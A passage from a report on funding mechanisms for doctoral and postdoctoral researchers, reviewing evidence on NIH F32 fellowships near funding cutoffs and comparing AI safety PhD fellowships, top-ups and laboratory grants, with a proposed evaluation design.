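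PhD grants can also last four years, while project jobs may be much shorter, and Cattaneo attributes the grants' advantage largely to this stability. But a supervisor with a four-year grant could offer an assistant the same stability, and a one-year fellowship could leave a student as worried about money as a short project job would. The Portuguese study cannot separate the benefit of having one's own grant from the benefit of longer funding.

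Selection may have biased the two results in opposite directions. Portuguese committees chose PhD grant holders partly for their research ideas, which would make individual grants look better. US professors may prefer to hire students who are already keen on laboratory work, which would make assistantships look better for research careers. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari's instruments are meant to remove this kind of bias, whereas the matching in the 2014 Portuguese analysis did not address differences between the two kinds of grant holder. The US finding is therefore stronger evidence, although it covers only the first job.

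Neither result applies directly to computer science. Most of its graduates don't need a long postdoc to get a permanent research job, so their first job may be a better guide to their careers than it is in biomedicine. But they also have many well-paid alternatives to research, and the closest figures, for engineering and computer science combined, show only that fellows were slightly better than assistants at finding work of any kind. To find out which mechanism produces more researchers in computer science, a study would have to compare fellows and assistants with similar records in the same departments, and record how closely the assistants' paid work matched their dissertations.

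## NIH postdoctoral fellowships: applicants near the funding cutoff

The studies of doctoral students had to rely on matching or on changes in the supply of funding. NIH gives fellowships to postdocs, who have finished a doctorate and are training in someone else's laboratory. It scores the applications, so economists can instead compare people who narrowly won with people who narrowly lost. Winning led to about one more paper over the next five years, and it probably raised the chance of a later NIH research grant by a few percentage points. Both results are less certain because NIH doesn't always fund the best scores first.

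### How NIH chooses postdoctoral fellows

NIH's postdoctoral fellowship, the F32, pays the postdoc a stipend for up to three years and also makes a payment to the institution. It supported 1,487 people in 2008, about 9% of everyone on NIH's training awards, according to *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Applicants must be US citizens or permanent residents. They write their own research proposal and find an established scientist to sponsor and mentor them.

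Outside scientists review the applicant, the sponsor, the proposal and the place where the fellow would work. In the years that economists have studied, each reviewer gave a score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). NIH averaged the scores and multiplied by 100, so 150 was better than 200. Each NIH institute has its own budget. If an institute can pay for 40 fellowships and funds applications in order of score, the 40th-best score is its cutoff.

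Applicants can't aim to score just inside the cutoff, because it depends on the budget and on everyone else's scores. The cutoff also differs between institutes and years, so it is unlikely to coincide everywhere with another rule that affects careers.

### Two applicants on either side

Suppose the cutoff is 180, and one applicant scores 179 and another 181. With ten reviewers each, the whole difference could come from one reviewer giving a 2.0 instead of a 1.8. But the first applicant may still miss out, and the second may still win. Landing inside the cutoff only raises the chance of a fellowship, so researchers use it as an instrumental variable and divide one jump by another:

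*effect of the fellowship = jump in papers at the cutoff ÷ jump in the chance of a fellowship at the cutoff.*

Suppose that 60% of applicants just on the funded side of the cutoff get a fellowship, and that all applicants in this group, with or without one, publish an average of 5.29 papers over five years. Among applicants just on the other side, 26% get a fellowship and the average is 5.00 papers. Dividing the difference in papers (0.29) by the difference in award rates (0.34) gives the fellowship's average effect, about 0.85 papers, for the people whose award depended on which side of the cutoff they landed.

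In practice, too few people score within a point or two of the cutoff, so researchers have to include applicants further away. They estimate an equation such as

*papers = β × fellowship + f(score) + other traits + chance,*

where β is the effect of the fellowship and f is a smooth curve that allows for better-scored applicants publishing more anyway. The risk is that f has the wrong shape, in which case β will include some of the ordinary difference between stronger and weaker applicants.

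### One more paper in five years

Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, used this method on NIH's records of successful and unsuccessful F32 applications from 1980 to 2000. They could match people to papers only by surname and initials, so they limited the analysis to applicants with uncommon surnames. This left 13,462 applications with scores within 100 points of the cutoff.

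Falling within the cutoff raised the chance of a fellowship by 34 percentage points. The table shows the cutoff estimates alongside simpler ones, which compare winners and losers after adjusting for their scores, backgrounds and earlier papers. The 95% ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome in the first five years | Average without a fellowship | Adjusted comparison | Cutoff estimate |
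|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4.56 | +0.65 (0.45 to 0.85) | +0.86 (0.06 to 1.66) |
| Papers, each divided by its number of authors | 1.28 | +0.18 (0.12 to 0.24) | +0.27 (0.03 to 0.51) |
| Citations | 200 | +5 (−9 to 20) | +23 (−34 to 79) |

Jacob and Lefgren later published the fellowship results separately in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (2011), and summarized the effect as about one additional publication, or a 20% increase. The effect seems to last, since the adjusted comparison also shows more papers in years six to ten. The cutoff estimate for those years is larger (1.2 extra papers on an average of 5.8) but could be due to chance.

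The cutoff estimate for the first five years is also imprecise, and its range almost reaches zero. With more flexible curves for f, the estimate rises to between 1.4 and 1.9 papers, but the margins of error widen to include zero.

Jacob and Lefgren also checked the method by applying it to papers published *before* the application, which the fellowship cannot have affected, and found a false "effect" of 0.5 papers. That could be chance, and the applicants' recorded traits taken together showed no reliable difference at the cutoff. The main estimate also adjusts for earlier papers. Still, the false effect is more than half the size of the main estimate, so the cutoff estimate would not be very convincing alone. The adjusted comparison gives a similar answer, which makes it more believable.

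The adjusted gain in papers, counted per author, was 0.21 for men and 0.13 for women. This difference could easily be due to chance, so it at most weakly supports the finding that NSF fellowships in the life sciences mainly helped men.

### What the losing applicants did

Jacob and Lefgren argue that if many funders are looking for the same good researchers, someone NIH turns down will often get money elsewhere. This may have kept these effects small.

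Their evidence for this explanation comes from established scientists who applied for an R01, NIH's standard research grant. An R01 was worth $1.7 million on average, yet winning one had no clear effect on how many papers a scientist published. Among applicants near the cutoff, the estimated effect was 0.85 extra papers over five years, compared with an average of 14.5. In a sample of applicants' papers, those by unsuccessful applicants were as likely as those by winners to acknowledge at least one source of funding.

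They had no such data for postdocs. A fellowship is likely to be a postdoc's main or only funding, whereas a senior scientist can draw on several grants and on co-authors' money. The larger relative effect on postdocs may mean that they found it harder to replace the lost funding.

Applicants who are turned down can take a postdoc job on a mentor's research grant, join a training grant that has a free place, apply to a foundation, try NIH again or leave academic research, according to *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2023). Jobs on grants seem to be a close substitute for the fellowship. While Congress was doubling NIH's budget, new F32 applications fell from about 2,100 in 1998 to 1,500 in 2002. Heggeness and colleagues suggest that supervisors had more money to hire postdocs, who then had less reason to apply for their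 own fellowships.

Most applicants continued to do some research. In Jacob and Lefgren's data, 91% published at least one paper in the five years after applying, and 77% did so in years six to ten. These figures overstate how many stayed in research, because they include some papers by other people with the same name, and early papers may report doctoral work. The adjusted comparison suggests that a fellowship raised the chance of publishing anything in the first five years by 8 percentage points, but the cutoff estimate is only 3 points and could be zero.

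### Later NIH grants

A fellowship might keep people in research for a few years without changing their long-term careers. To test this, Heggeness and colleagues checked whether people who applied for an F32 from 1996 to 2008 won an NIH research grant four or more years later. They followed 14,276 applicants until 2015 and matched those who received the fellowship with those who didn't, instead of using a funding cutoff.

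Their working paper, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (2018), reported that a fellowship raised the chance of a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of an R01 by 4.6 to 6.1 points. The 2023 article's estimates are lower, at 4.0 to 6.3 points for any research award and 2.6 to 4.6 points for an R01. Without matching, 26.6% of fellows and 16.5% of non-fellows won a research award, so the 2023 estimates for any research award are at least a third smaller than the raw gap of 10.1 points.

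The higher figures in the working paper come from matching that couldn't account for the review score. This is a serious weakness, because fellows' scores averaged 162 and the others' averaged 194. The range in the 2023 article comes from matches that do use the score.

Even 6.3 points may be too high. That estimate comes from matching people on many traits at once, which can leave larger differences in their scores. Matching on the score alone gave an estimate of 4.0 points. In a smaller sample, first balanced by institute and year, the estimate was 1.5 points and could have been zero. About 4 points is therefore a reasonable guess, but the true effect could be smaller.

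In their 2007 paper, Jacob and Lefgren found no clear effect on the amount of NIH money people received in years six to ten, although Heggeness and colleagues cite the 2011 article as finding that fellows received more. The 2007 estimates for the chance of receiving *any* NIH money are easier to compare. The adjusted comparison gives a gain of 4 percentage points. The cutoff estimate is close to zero, but its margin of error includes 4 points, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

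Heggeness and colleagues suggest that fellows benefit from having written a grant proposal early in their careers, but this can't explain the gap between winners and losers, because the losers had written one too. More independence during the postdoc and the prestige of the award are better explanations. Fellows were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to apply for a later research grant, so much of the gain may come from more people applying rather than from better applications.

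### Funding out of score order

A cutoff study works best when the funder follows its reviewers' scores. Good Science Project, a group that writes about science funding, points out that NIH doesn't have to, because federal regulations make its reviewers' recommendations "advisory only". Heggeness and colleagues interviewed program officers at four institutes and learned that staff read the whole application and consider the training environment and the institute's research priorities. Staff then argue for their preferred applicants in a meeting and send recommendations to the director, who makes the final decision.

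From 1996 to 2008, 12.3% of F32 decisions went against the order of the scores. The share ranged from 6.9% to 20.9% across funding rounds. Heggeness and colleagues conclude that so much discretion makes the cutoff method invalid for these fellowships.

Staff have discretion over awards, so the method can't assume that everyone inside the cutoff wins and everyone outside it loses. In Jacob and Lefgren's data, 26% of applicants inside the cutoff didn't get the fellowship or turned it down, and 7% of those outside got one anyway. Jacob and Lefgren allow for such cases by dividing the difference in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in the chance of an award. Staff make their choices after the reviewers have set the scores, so they can't change which side of the cutoff an applicant lands on.

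However, discretion makes the cutoffs hard to locate. NIH did not publish them, so Jacob and Lefgren inferred where each would have been if the institute had followed the scores. They did this for each institute and year, but Heggeness and colleagues found that institutes make decisions separately in each of the year's three funding rounds. Some applicants whom Jacob and Lefgren place just inside the cutoff may therefore have been well outside the cutoff for their round. Such errors make the jump in funding smaller, and the result then depends more on the shape of the curve. A jump of 34 points shows that the reconstructed cutoffs mattered, but not that all of them were right.

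The results are also weak evidence about institutes where staff paid less attention to the scores. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* reports that some institutes fund research grants mainly in the order of their rankings, while others do not. When Jacob and Lefgren studied R01s, they dropped the institutes and years in which funding departed most from the scores. Doing the same for the F32, with a separate cutoff for each round, would be a good test of their result.

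Matching isn't a safe alternative, because discretion can bias it more directly. Heggeness and colleagues' own interviews suggest that traits missing from their data could have affected who won, since staff read proposals and reviewers' comments that the researchers reduced to a single score. The researchers nonetheless argue that the institutes couldn't see those traits either. If staff favored people whose work suited NIH's priorities, those people would have been more likely to win NIH grants later even without a fellowship.

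How much this matters depends on whether staff can tell who will succeed. In *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, Ginther and Heggeness studied the same applicants and found that peer review predicted later research independence better than staff discretion did, according to the University of Kansas' *Peer review process best method to determine scientific funding, study finds* (2020). This makes it less likely that staff were picking out the applicants who would do best. Knowing why staff departed from the scores in each case would help, but NIH's records may not show this. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Selected NIH Institutes Met Requirements to Document Peer Review*, a review of research grants from fiscal year 2018, concluded that the institutes could do more to track and explain their funding decisions.

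### What carries over to doctoral students

The comparison group is what makes these studies most useful to a funder of doctoral students. Unsuccessful applicants often do similar work in a similar laboratory, paid from their supervisor's grant, so the studies come close to testing a fellowship against project pay. But neither study recorded how each unsuccessful applicant was paid. Some left research, so part of the fellows' advantage may come from having a research job rather than from having their own funding.

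The result also differs from the finding for doctoral students in US biomedicine, where research assistants were more likely than fellows and trainees to take research jobs. This may be because postdocs are already trained. About 77% of F32 applicants had published in the five years before they applied, compared with 7% of the matched NSF applicants. A postdoc who can already run a project may gain more from freedom, while a new doctoral student may gain more from working closely with a supervisor. If so, the F32 results are a better guide to the last years of a doctorate than to the first. They can't show whether a fellowship helps students finish, because nearly everyone in these studies already had a doctorate or a medical degree.

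The cutoff results are most useful to a funder deciding whether to add ten more fellowships to an existing program, because they describe applicants NIH nearly turned down.

Both studies also define success in ways that suit NIH. Heggeness and colleagues count only NIH grants, so they can't distinguish someone who quit research from a scientist who runs a laboratory with money from a private institute or does important research at a company. Jacob and Lefgren use a broader measure, counting papers, but they leave out journals in fields such as mathematics and physics, where they thought a match was probably a mistake. A fellow who moved into one of those fields would seem to have stopped publishing. In computer science, where many researchers work at companies, counting government grants would miss even more of the people a funder wants to support.

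The gains are modest for the money. Heggeness and colleagues put the cost of a typical two-year fellowship at about $120,000. If each fellowship raises the chance of a later NIH research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points, it takes 16 to 25 fellowships, or $1.9 million to $3.0 million, to produce one more scientist with such an award. The net cost to NIH is lower, because its research grants would otherwise have paid many of the same postdocs, but an outside funder would pay the full amount.

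## Fellowships for doctoral students in AI safety

Three private funders have offered fellowships to doctoral students interested in the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy made its last awards in 2022, and the Future of Life Institute is not taking applications this fall. The Cooperative AI Foundation still accepts applications, but its latest fellows mostly got research budgets rather than living stipends. None of the three appears to have published a comparison of its fellows with the applicants it rejected, so nobody can say how much difference the awards made.

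### The three programs

Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, said in *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) that it wanted to support a few promising machine learning researchers and build a community among them. It planned gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could meet each other and other researchers. More than 180 people applied for the first class and 397 for the 2021 class, which had four or five fellows.

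Bergal (2021) posted the last call for applications, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, to a mailing list for women in machine learning. It offered tuition, a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research costs each year, for up to five years. The grants database in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists five classes, which cost about $8.7 million for about 40 students, or roughly $220,000 per student. Five years on the 2021 terms would cost $250,000 before tuition. The average is probably lower because many fellows were already partway through their doctorates. The database lists no class after 2022 and gives no reason for the program's end.

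The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, runs the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, funded it. An outside panel of 25 academics chose the first class of eight doctoral fellows and one postdoc from almost 100 applications (Jones, *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, 2022). Open Philanthropy paid half the cost of five of the doctoral fellowships (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2022).

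The Future of Life Institute pays tuition and fees for five years, possibly longer, plus a stipend and $10,000 a year for expenses such as travel and computing. The institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* gives the stipend as $40,000 at universities in the United States, the UK and Canada. In other countries, the institute adjusts the amount to local conditions, according to Chen and Jin, two of the first fellows. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* gives slightly less generous terms for the last round, in which the institute covers the doctoral program's own stipend, up to $40,000.

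Later classes were much smaller, with three fellows in 2023 and two each in 2024 and 2025. Six of the 15 fellows were at the University of California, Berkeley. The institute took applications for another round until November 2025 but lists no technical fellows for 2026.

The Future of Life Institute will take no applications for its PhD fellowships in fall 2026. It says in *Fellowships* that it is pausing to reflect on the program and reassess its direction, and that it has no timeline to share. It has given no other reason. The pause also covers its postdoctoral fellowships and a smaller program that offers the same terms and has had five fellows (*US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*).

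The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity based in England, supports research on how AI systems and people with different goals can work together and avoid conflict. It chose 16 PhD fellows from 177 applications for its first cohort (*Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*) and 14 from 240 for its second (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). Staff and outside experts review the applications in two stages.

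| | Open Philanthropy (2021 call) | Future of Life Institute (2025 call) | Cooperative AI Foundation (2026 cohort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living costs | $40,000 a year | Program's stipend, up to $40,000 a year | Top-up to $40,000 a year for a few fellows |
| Research costs | $10,000 a year | $10,000 a year | Conference and compute budgets for all |
| Length | Up to 5 years, renewable | 5 years, extension possible | Up to 3 years |
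| Students with other funding | Welcome | Restricted if already in a doctorate | Welcome |
| Topic | Fellow decides, within a broad mandate | AI existential safety | Cooperative AI |
| Doctoral fellows so far | About 40 | 15 | 30 |
| Status, December 2026 | Ended | Paused | Open until December 20 |

### Students who already have funding

The Future of Life Institute initially limited its fellowships to people starting a doctorate in 2022, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021). It soon opened them to current students "who would not otherwise have funding to work on AI existential safety research".

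This rule concerns funding for the topic rather than the student's income. A research assistant on a computer vision grant has a salary, but the grant doesn't cover research on whether AI systems deceive their users. That student could qualify, while one whose supervisor already has a safety grant probably could not. The rule therefore makes the institute less likely to pay for safety research that someone else would have funded. But it is hard to enforce, since both the student and the supervisor benefit from saying that no other money is available.

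The rule also does not cover new students, and displacement may be greatest among them, because a strong applicant to a US computer science program usually gets an offer with several years of support anyway. The institute's award still lets such a student work on safety from the first year, which an assistantship might not allow.

Open Philanthropy invited students who already had funding to apply if the program's mission and community appealed to them. For many of these students, the award must have replaced other money, so its benefit had to come mostly from freedom, contacts and prestige.

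*Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI* explains that the Future of Life Institute also requires a supervisor to confirm support for the student's safety work. This is sensible, because the engineering fellows Denton and colleagues interviewed still depended on their supervisors' support. But the requirement could exclude a student at a university where no professor is interested in the subject. The institute helps applicants avoid this problem by reimbursing those on its shortlist for application fees at up to five doctoral programs. In early rounds, it also invited them to a session on suitable research groups.

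### Full support and top-ups

The Cooperative AI Foundation's living support is a top-up, which raises a student's existing stipend to a fixed level:

*top-up = $40,000 − existing stipend, or zero if the stipend is already $40,000 or more.*

In its first call, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave the example of a student with a $25,000 stipend who gets another $15,000. The top-up doesn't cover tuition that the university or supervisor would normally pay.

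A research assistant who earns $36,000, about the median at large US research universities, shows how this differs from full support:

| | Full fellowship of $40,000 | Top-up to $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Funder pays for living costs | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Student's income | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Supervisor's grant saves | $36,000, plus any tuition it paid | Nothing |
| Student has to work on the supervisor's grant | No | Yes |

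Both students have the same income, but the full fellowship costs the funder ten times as much, and most of that money replaces what the supervisor's grant would have paid. It does free the student from having to work on that grant. The top-up displaces almost no other funding but gives the student little additional independence. It therefore makes most sense when low pay is the main obstacle, for instance at a university where students need a second job. It does little for a well-paid student whose supervisor's grant is on the wrong topic.

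Top-ups can also reward universities for paying less. If the university in the example cut its stipend to $30,000, the foundation's payment would rise to $10,000 and the student would lose nothing. The foundation asks universities to confirm what each student receives, which catches false claims by students but wouldn't stop a university from cutting its stipend. A fixed payment of, say, $5,000 per student would remove this incentive, though it would also go to students who are already well paid.

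The foundation has become more selective about living support. Its first call offered all fellows up to $40,000 a year. For the 2026 cohort, it reserved this support for "Scholars", who ranked in the top 1% of applicants, which would be two or three out of 240. According to Granted AI's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellows Program (2026 Cohort)*, every fellow gets yearly conference and compute budgets, travel money for the foundation's events and, where possible, early access to new AI models. The summary of the current call, Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*, lists compute, conference and wellbeing budgets but no living stipend, so it is unclear whether the larger awards will continue.

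A compute budget could change a student's research more than a small raise would, because experiments on large models can cost more than a supervisor can pay. It is also unlikely to replace other money unless the supervisor already had a budget for the same experiments. At least nine of the 14 fellows in the 2026 cohort were already doctoral students, and one held an NSF fellowship. The award cannot have led these nine to start a doctorate, so any benefit must come from better research, a change of topic or a higher chance of finishing.

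### Which topics count

The Future of Life Institute funds analysis of how AI could most plausibly cause an existential catastrophe, which it defines as an event that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for example by causing human extinction. It also funds technical research that could help make this risk extremely low, including work on giving AI systems objectives that don't reward deceiving their overseers or amassing resources.

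Some projects qualify only if the student makes a good case for them. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its outputs, counts to the extent that it helps predict whether the model could cause a catastrophe in new situations. Preventing collisions between self-driving cars or making AI systems more capable doesn't count by itself, but either could count as part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. Two students could therefore propose the same experiments and get different decisions. Reviewers have to judge the student's argument about the distant future as well as the experiments, which are easier to check.

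The Cooperative AI Foundation has a narrower scope and generally doesn't fund work on making one AI system do what one person wants, which is a large part of AI safety research. Its reviewers consider a project's quality and what it would add, including how likely someone else is to do very similar work soon. Fellows can depart from their original proposals, but the foundation renews their awards each year only if they keep working on cooperative AI.

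Such a condition keeps the money in the field the donor cares about, but it can hold a student to a topic that no longer seems important. A fellow who decides after two years that single-agent problems matter more would have to give up the award or continue work that seems less valuable. AI research changes quickly enough for this to be a concern in a five-year doctorate. A funder could reduce the risk by letting fellows move to any topic in AI safety after the first year, as NSF lets its fellows change fields.

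Open Philanthropy gave its fellows a "broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable. It chose them for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and interest in AI's long-term effects. Catherine, a staff member on its technical AI team, wrote in an online discussion that most fellows were not early-career AI safety researchers. Another participant replied that the justification for funding them must then be quite different. This broad approach looks inefficient if a funder wants more safety research soon. It is easier to defend as a way to interest very talented people in the subject, but then the funder should check whether the fellows' interests changed.

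The Future of Life Institute also tries to influence where fellows work afterwards. Its current terms ask fellows to agree to donate half of their gross pay, including bonuses and stock options, to charity if they join a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI within two years of completing the fellowship. This applies even to jobs on a safety team. The institute considers such a move harmful if the company is racing to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and isn't pushing for strong, binding regulation.

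The pledge could keep some fellows in universities and nonprofits, where they can criticize the companies more freely. It could also put off applicants who think they would do their best safety work inside a company, with access to the most advanced models. NSF's fellowship has no comparable obligation.

### What the fellows did later

The Future of Life Institute has published a list of 15 papers involving five of its 15 fellows. Eleven of the papers come from the laboratory of Zhijing Jin, a 2022 fellow who is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. One of these 11 appeared at a conference in 2022, so the fellowship can have contributed little to it. The list shows that some fellows have done relevant work, but not how productive the fellows are as a group.

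Three of the 2022 fellows, Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, worked together on a 2023 paper about the limits of training AI systems on human feedback. A fellowship community should encourage this kind of collaboration, though the three might have met anyway in such a small field. The first class's five years end in 2027, and the Cooperative AI Foundation announced its first fellows only in January 2025, so it's too early to compare completion rates for either program.

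Open Philanthropy's fellows have had longer to build their careers, which vary widely. Dan Hendrycks, a 2020 fellow, later founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Aidan Gomez, a 2019 fellow, co-founded Cohere, a company that develops and sells language models. Both have been influential, but only Hendrycks's work is clearly a success for a program meant to reduce risks from AI.

Many fellows were also exceptional before they won the fellowship. Noam Brown, from the first class, had already created the first AI to defeat top humans at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison had helped found DeepMind's AlphaGo project. The fellows' later success may therefore be mostly a selection effect. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published a review of the program, though it may have done one internally.

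High retention rates can mislead in the same way. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 people from nine short programs, found that about 80% were still working in AI safety, but it couldn't show how many would have done so without the programs.

### A comparison with rejected finalists

The funders could learn much more by comparing their fellows with the applicants they narrowly rejected. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, checked 17 AI safety programs, most of them shorter than six months, and found that none had published a comparison group. She proposed a regression discontinuity study, which would use the application scores programs already have to compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff. A program could do much of this without a survey, because whether someone works in AI safety or has published is often public.

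Doctoral fellowships suit this method well. They last long enough to change a career, and a dissertation is a public record of what the student worked on. They also turn down many strong applicants, including about 99% of those who applied to Open Philanthropy in 2021. An evaluation could work as follows:

1. **List the finalists.** The funder takes everyone who reached the last round and their scores before the final decision. The Future of Life Institute has its shortlist, and the Cooperative AI Foundation has the applicants who got a full review.
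2. **Keep people in their original groups.** Anyone who got an offer counts as a winner, even after turning it down. Otherwise the best applicants, who have the most alternatives, could drop out of the comparison.
3. **Record the alternative.** The funder finds out whether each rejected finalist started a doctorate, who paid for it and whether the pay came with a required topic.
4. **Fix the outcomes in advance.** These could include the dissertation topic, completion, and research work in AI safety two years after the funding ended.
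5. **Publish the results whatever they are.** An outside researcher does the analysis, so that the funder can't drop an unfavorable result.

The third step would fill the main gap in the studies of NSF fellows and NIH postdocs, which lacked data on how each unsuccessful applicant was funded. If most rejected finalists did the same safety research while working as research assistants, the fellowship added little. If they got equally good pay but worked on something else, the fellowship's main benefit was the choice of topic.

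The timing in the fourth step matters because fellows must work on safety to keep their funding. If they work on safety during the award, that shows only that the topic condition works. Their choices after the funding ends are better evidence of a lasting effect. The evaluators should also count safety jobs at AI companies separately, since the Future of Life Institute regards these jobs as harmful and other funders may not.

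The funders would need to share their lists, because someone rejected by one could easily have won money from another. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute chose five of the same people in 2022. If two equally good fellowships each fund the other's rejected finalists, a study of either one alone will show no benefit, even if both help a great deal. Rejected finalists on the Future of Life Institute's shortlist also got some help with their applications, so comparing them with fellows would show the effect of the award beyond that help.

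Small numbers are the biggest problem. Suppose half of all finalists would end up in AI safety without an award. With 15 fellows and 15 rejected finalists, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 36 percentage points either way. Pooling the roughly 80 different people who have won awards from the three funders with 80 rejected finalists would reduce it to about 15:

*1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 80 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.155.*

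That is still far too imprecise to detect an effect like the 2.5-point gain in completion among NSF fellows, but it could detect a large effect on what people work on, which these funders care about most. Since the larger sample would include applicants far from the cutoff, the evaluators should adjust for scores and check whether the estimate is similar among the applicants closest to it.

A stronger design would use a lottery for close decisions. With 14 places, the Cooperative AI Foundation could fund its top eight applicants and draw the other six at random from the next 12. After five rounds, it could compare 30 lottery winners with 30 losers, with a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Other funders could run their own lotteries to add to the sample.

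In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's article, a staff member of MATS, a short research program, objected to random selection because the field may have only a few years before AI matches human abilities, so choosing even slightly weaker fellows would be a significant loss. This is a reasonable argument against drawing lots among all applicants, but a much weaker one when reviewers can't tell which of 12 finalists are better. Thomas-Walters also cites a senior researcher's later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two rated strongest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

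MATS's representative also pointed out that nobody can directly observe how much a program reduces existential risk, and that counts of papers or jobs may be misleading. Experts could help by rating the finalists' dissertations without knowing who had won. Their ratings would still depend on their views about which research matters, so the funders should choose experts who disagree.

Privacy is easier to deal with. Applicants submitted their materials for a selection decision, not a study of their careers. Thomas-Walters recommends asking past applicants for consent or documenting a legitimate interest in using their data, and analyzing the data without names. New application forms could include a consent box, which the Cooperative AI Foundation could add for its next round. The Future of Life Institute could start with its 2022 finalists while it reassesses its program.

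## AI safety money paid through supervisors and doctoral centres

Some AI safety funders pay doctoral students through grants to their professors, and the British government supports a doctoral centre in safe AI at the University of York. A grant to a professor can lead to research within months and can draw an established scientist into the field, but the student's topic and pay depend on that professor. The centre takes longer to get going, but it teaches its students and doesn't rely on one supervisor's grant to pay them. There appear to be no published figures for either approach on how many students finish or stay in AI safety.

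### Grants to professors

In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted Stanford University $1,337,600 over four years for research by Percy Liang, a computer science professor, and about three graduate students. Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the work (Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*). Later that year, Open Philanthropy made two gifts totaling $1,450,016 to the University of California, Berkeley for a four-year project with four graduate students. The project's leaders, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, would each spend about 20% of their time on it (Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*).

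These grants come to about $111,000 and $91,000 per student per year. An Open Philanthropy fellow on the 2021 terms cost $50,000 a year plus tuition. The comparison is rough because a laboratory grant usually also covers expenses such as equipment and university overhead. Still, a funder that only wants to support students can probably support more of them with fellowships.

Open Philanthropy's goals for the Stanford grant were to build a pipeline of younger researchers, solve technical problems and establish AI safety as a research field. A professor who moves a fifth of their research into safety may go on supervising students in it for decades, which a fellowship for one student can't guarantee. In 2016, Open Philanthropy also made a larger grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch a center at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. It hoped the center would make it easier for researchers to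 learn about AI safety and work on it (Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*).

Laboratory grants can also buy far more computing power than a fellow's research budget can. Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $1,111,000 over three years so that Jacob Steinhardt, another professor there, could fund students. In May 2025, it added $2,587,634 over three years just for computing, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. That is about $860,000 a year for Steinhardt, his graduate students and others at Berkeley to share.

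Money for a laboratory doesn't always reach doctoral students. In 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) began funding a $371,000 project at Oxford on making language models harder to manipulate. The money supports research staff, computing, testing and conference travel, according to the University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant*. Coefficient Giving also gave $1 million to Maksym Andriushchenko, who joined a German research institute in September 2025 and is building a new AI safety group (ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving*). A grant like that could create student places over many years, but the funder has to rely on the group leader to create them.

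### How a grant settles the student's topic

The funder and the professor usually agree on the research question before a student joins one of these grants. For a 2025 call on which it expected to spend about $40 million, Coefficient Giving drew up a list of research areas with its technical advisors. Researchers then proposed projects, and Coefficient Giving chose which to fund. A student who joins a funded project can still shape the details.

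Pascal Poupart of the University of Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi of Carleton University won $412,500 over two years to work with their PhD students and a postdoc. The project concerns systems that coordinate several AI agents, and the researchers will train these systems to follow rules that prevent unsafe actions, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

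If the professors' current students do the work, the grant may not add anyone to the university. It could still increase safety research by moving students from other topics.

The 2017 grants were looser. Liang planned to start with some of four topics:

- defending machine learning systems against deliberate attacks;
- verifying that such systems work as intended;
- getting models to recognize what they don't know;
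- using ordinary language to tell AI systems what to do.

Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems mattered most, but decided to leave him free to choose what to work on and to discuss the disagreements over time. Its program officer, Daniel Dewey, had previously doubted one line of research until Liang persuaded him that it was likely to be useful. Levine and Dragan started with the problem of robots that behave badly because their designers gave them the wrong objective, and they were also free to change direction.

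This flexibility is valuable in a fast-moving field, but students benefit only if the professor extends it to them, and Shibayama's work in Japan suggests that many supervisors have reasons not to. A funder could ask for part of a grant to go to projects that students propose.

### The Alignment Project's short grants

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, leads a fund called the Alignment Project. Its partners include other governments, foundations and AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first round, the institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 (UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and totalled about £27 million, an average of roughly £450,000 each.

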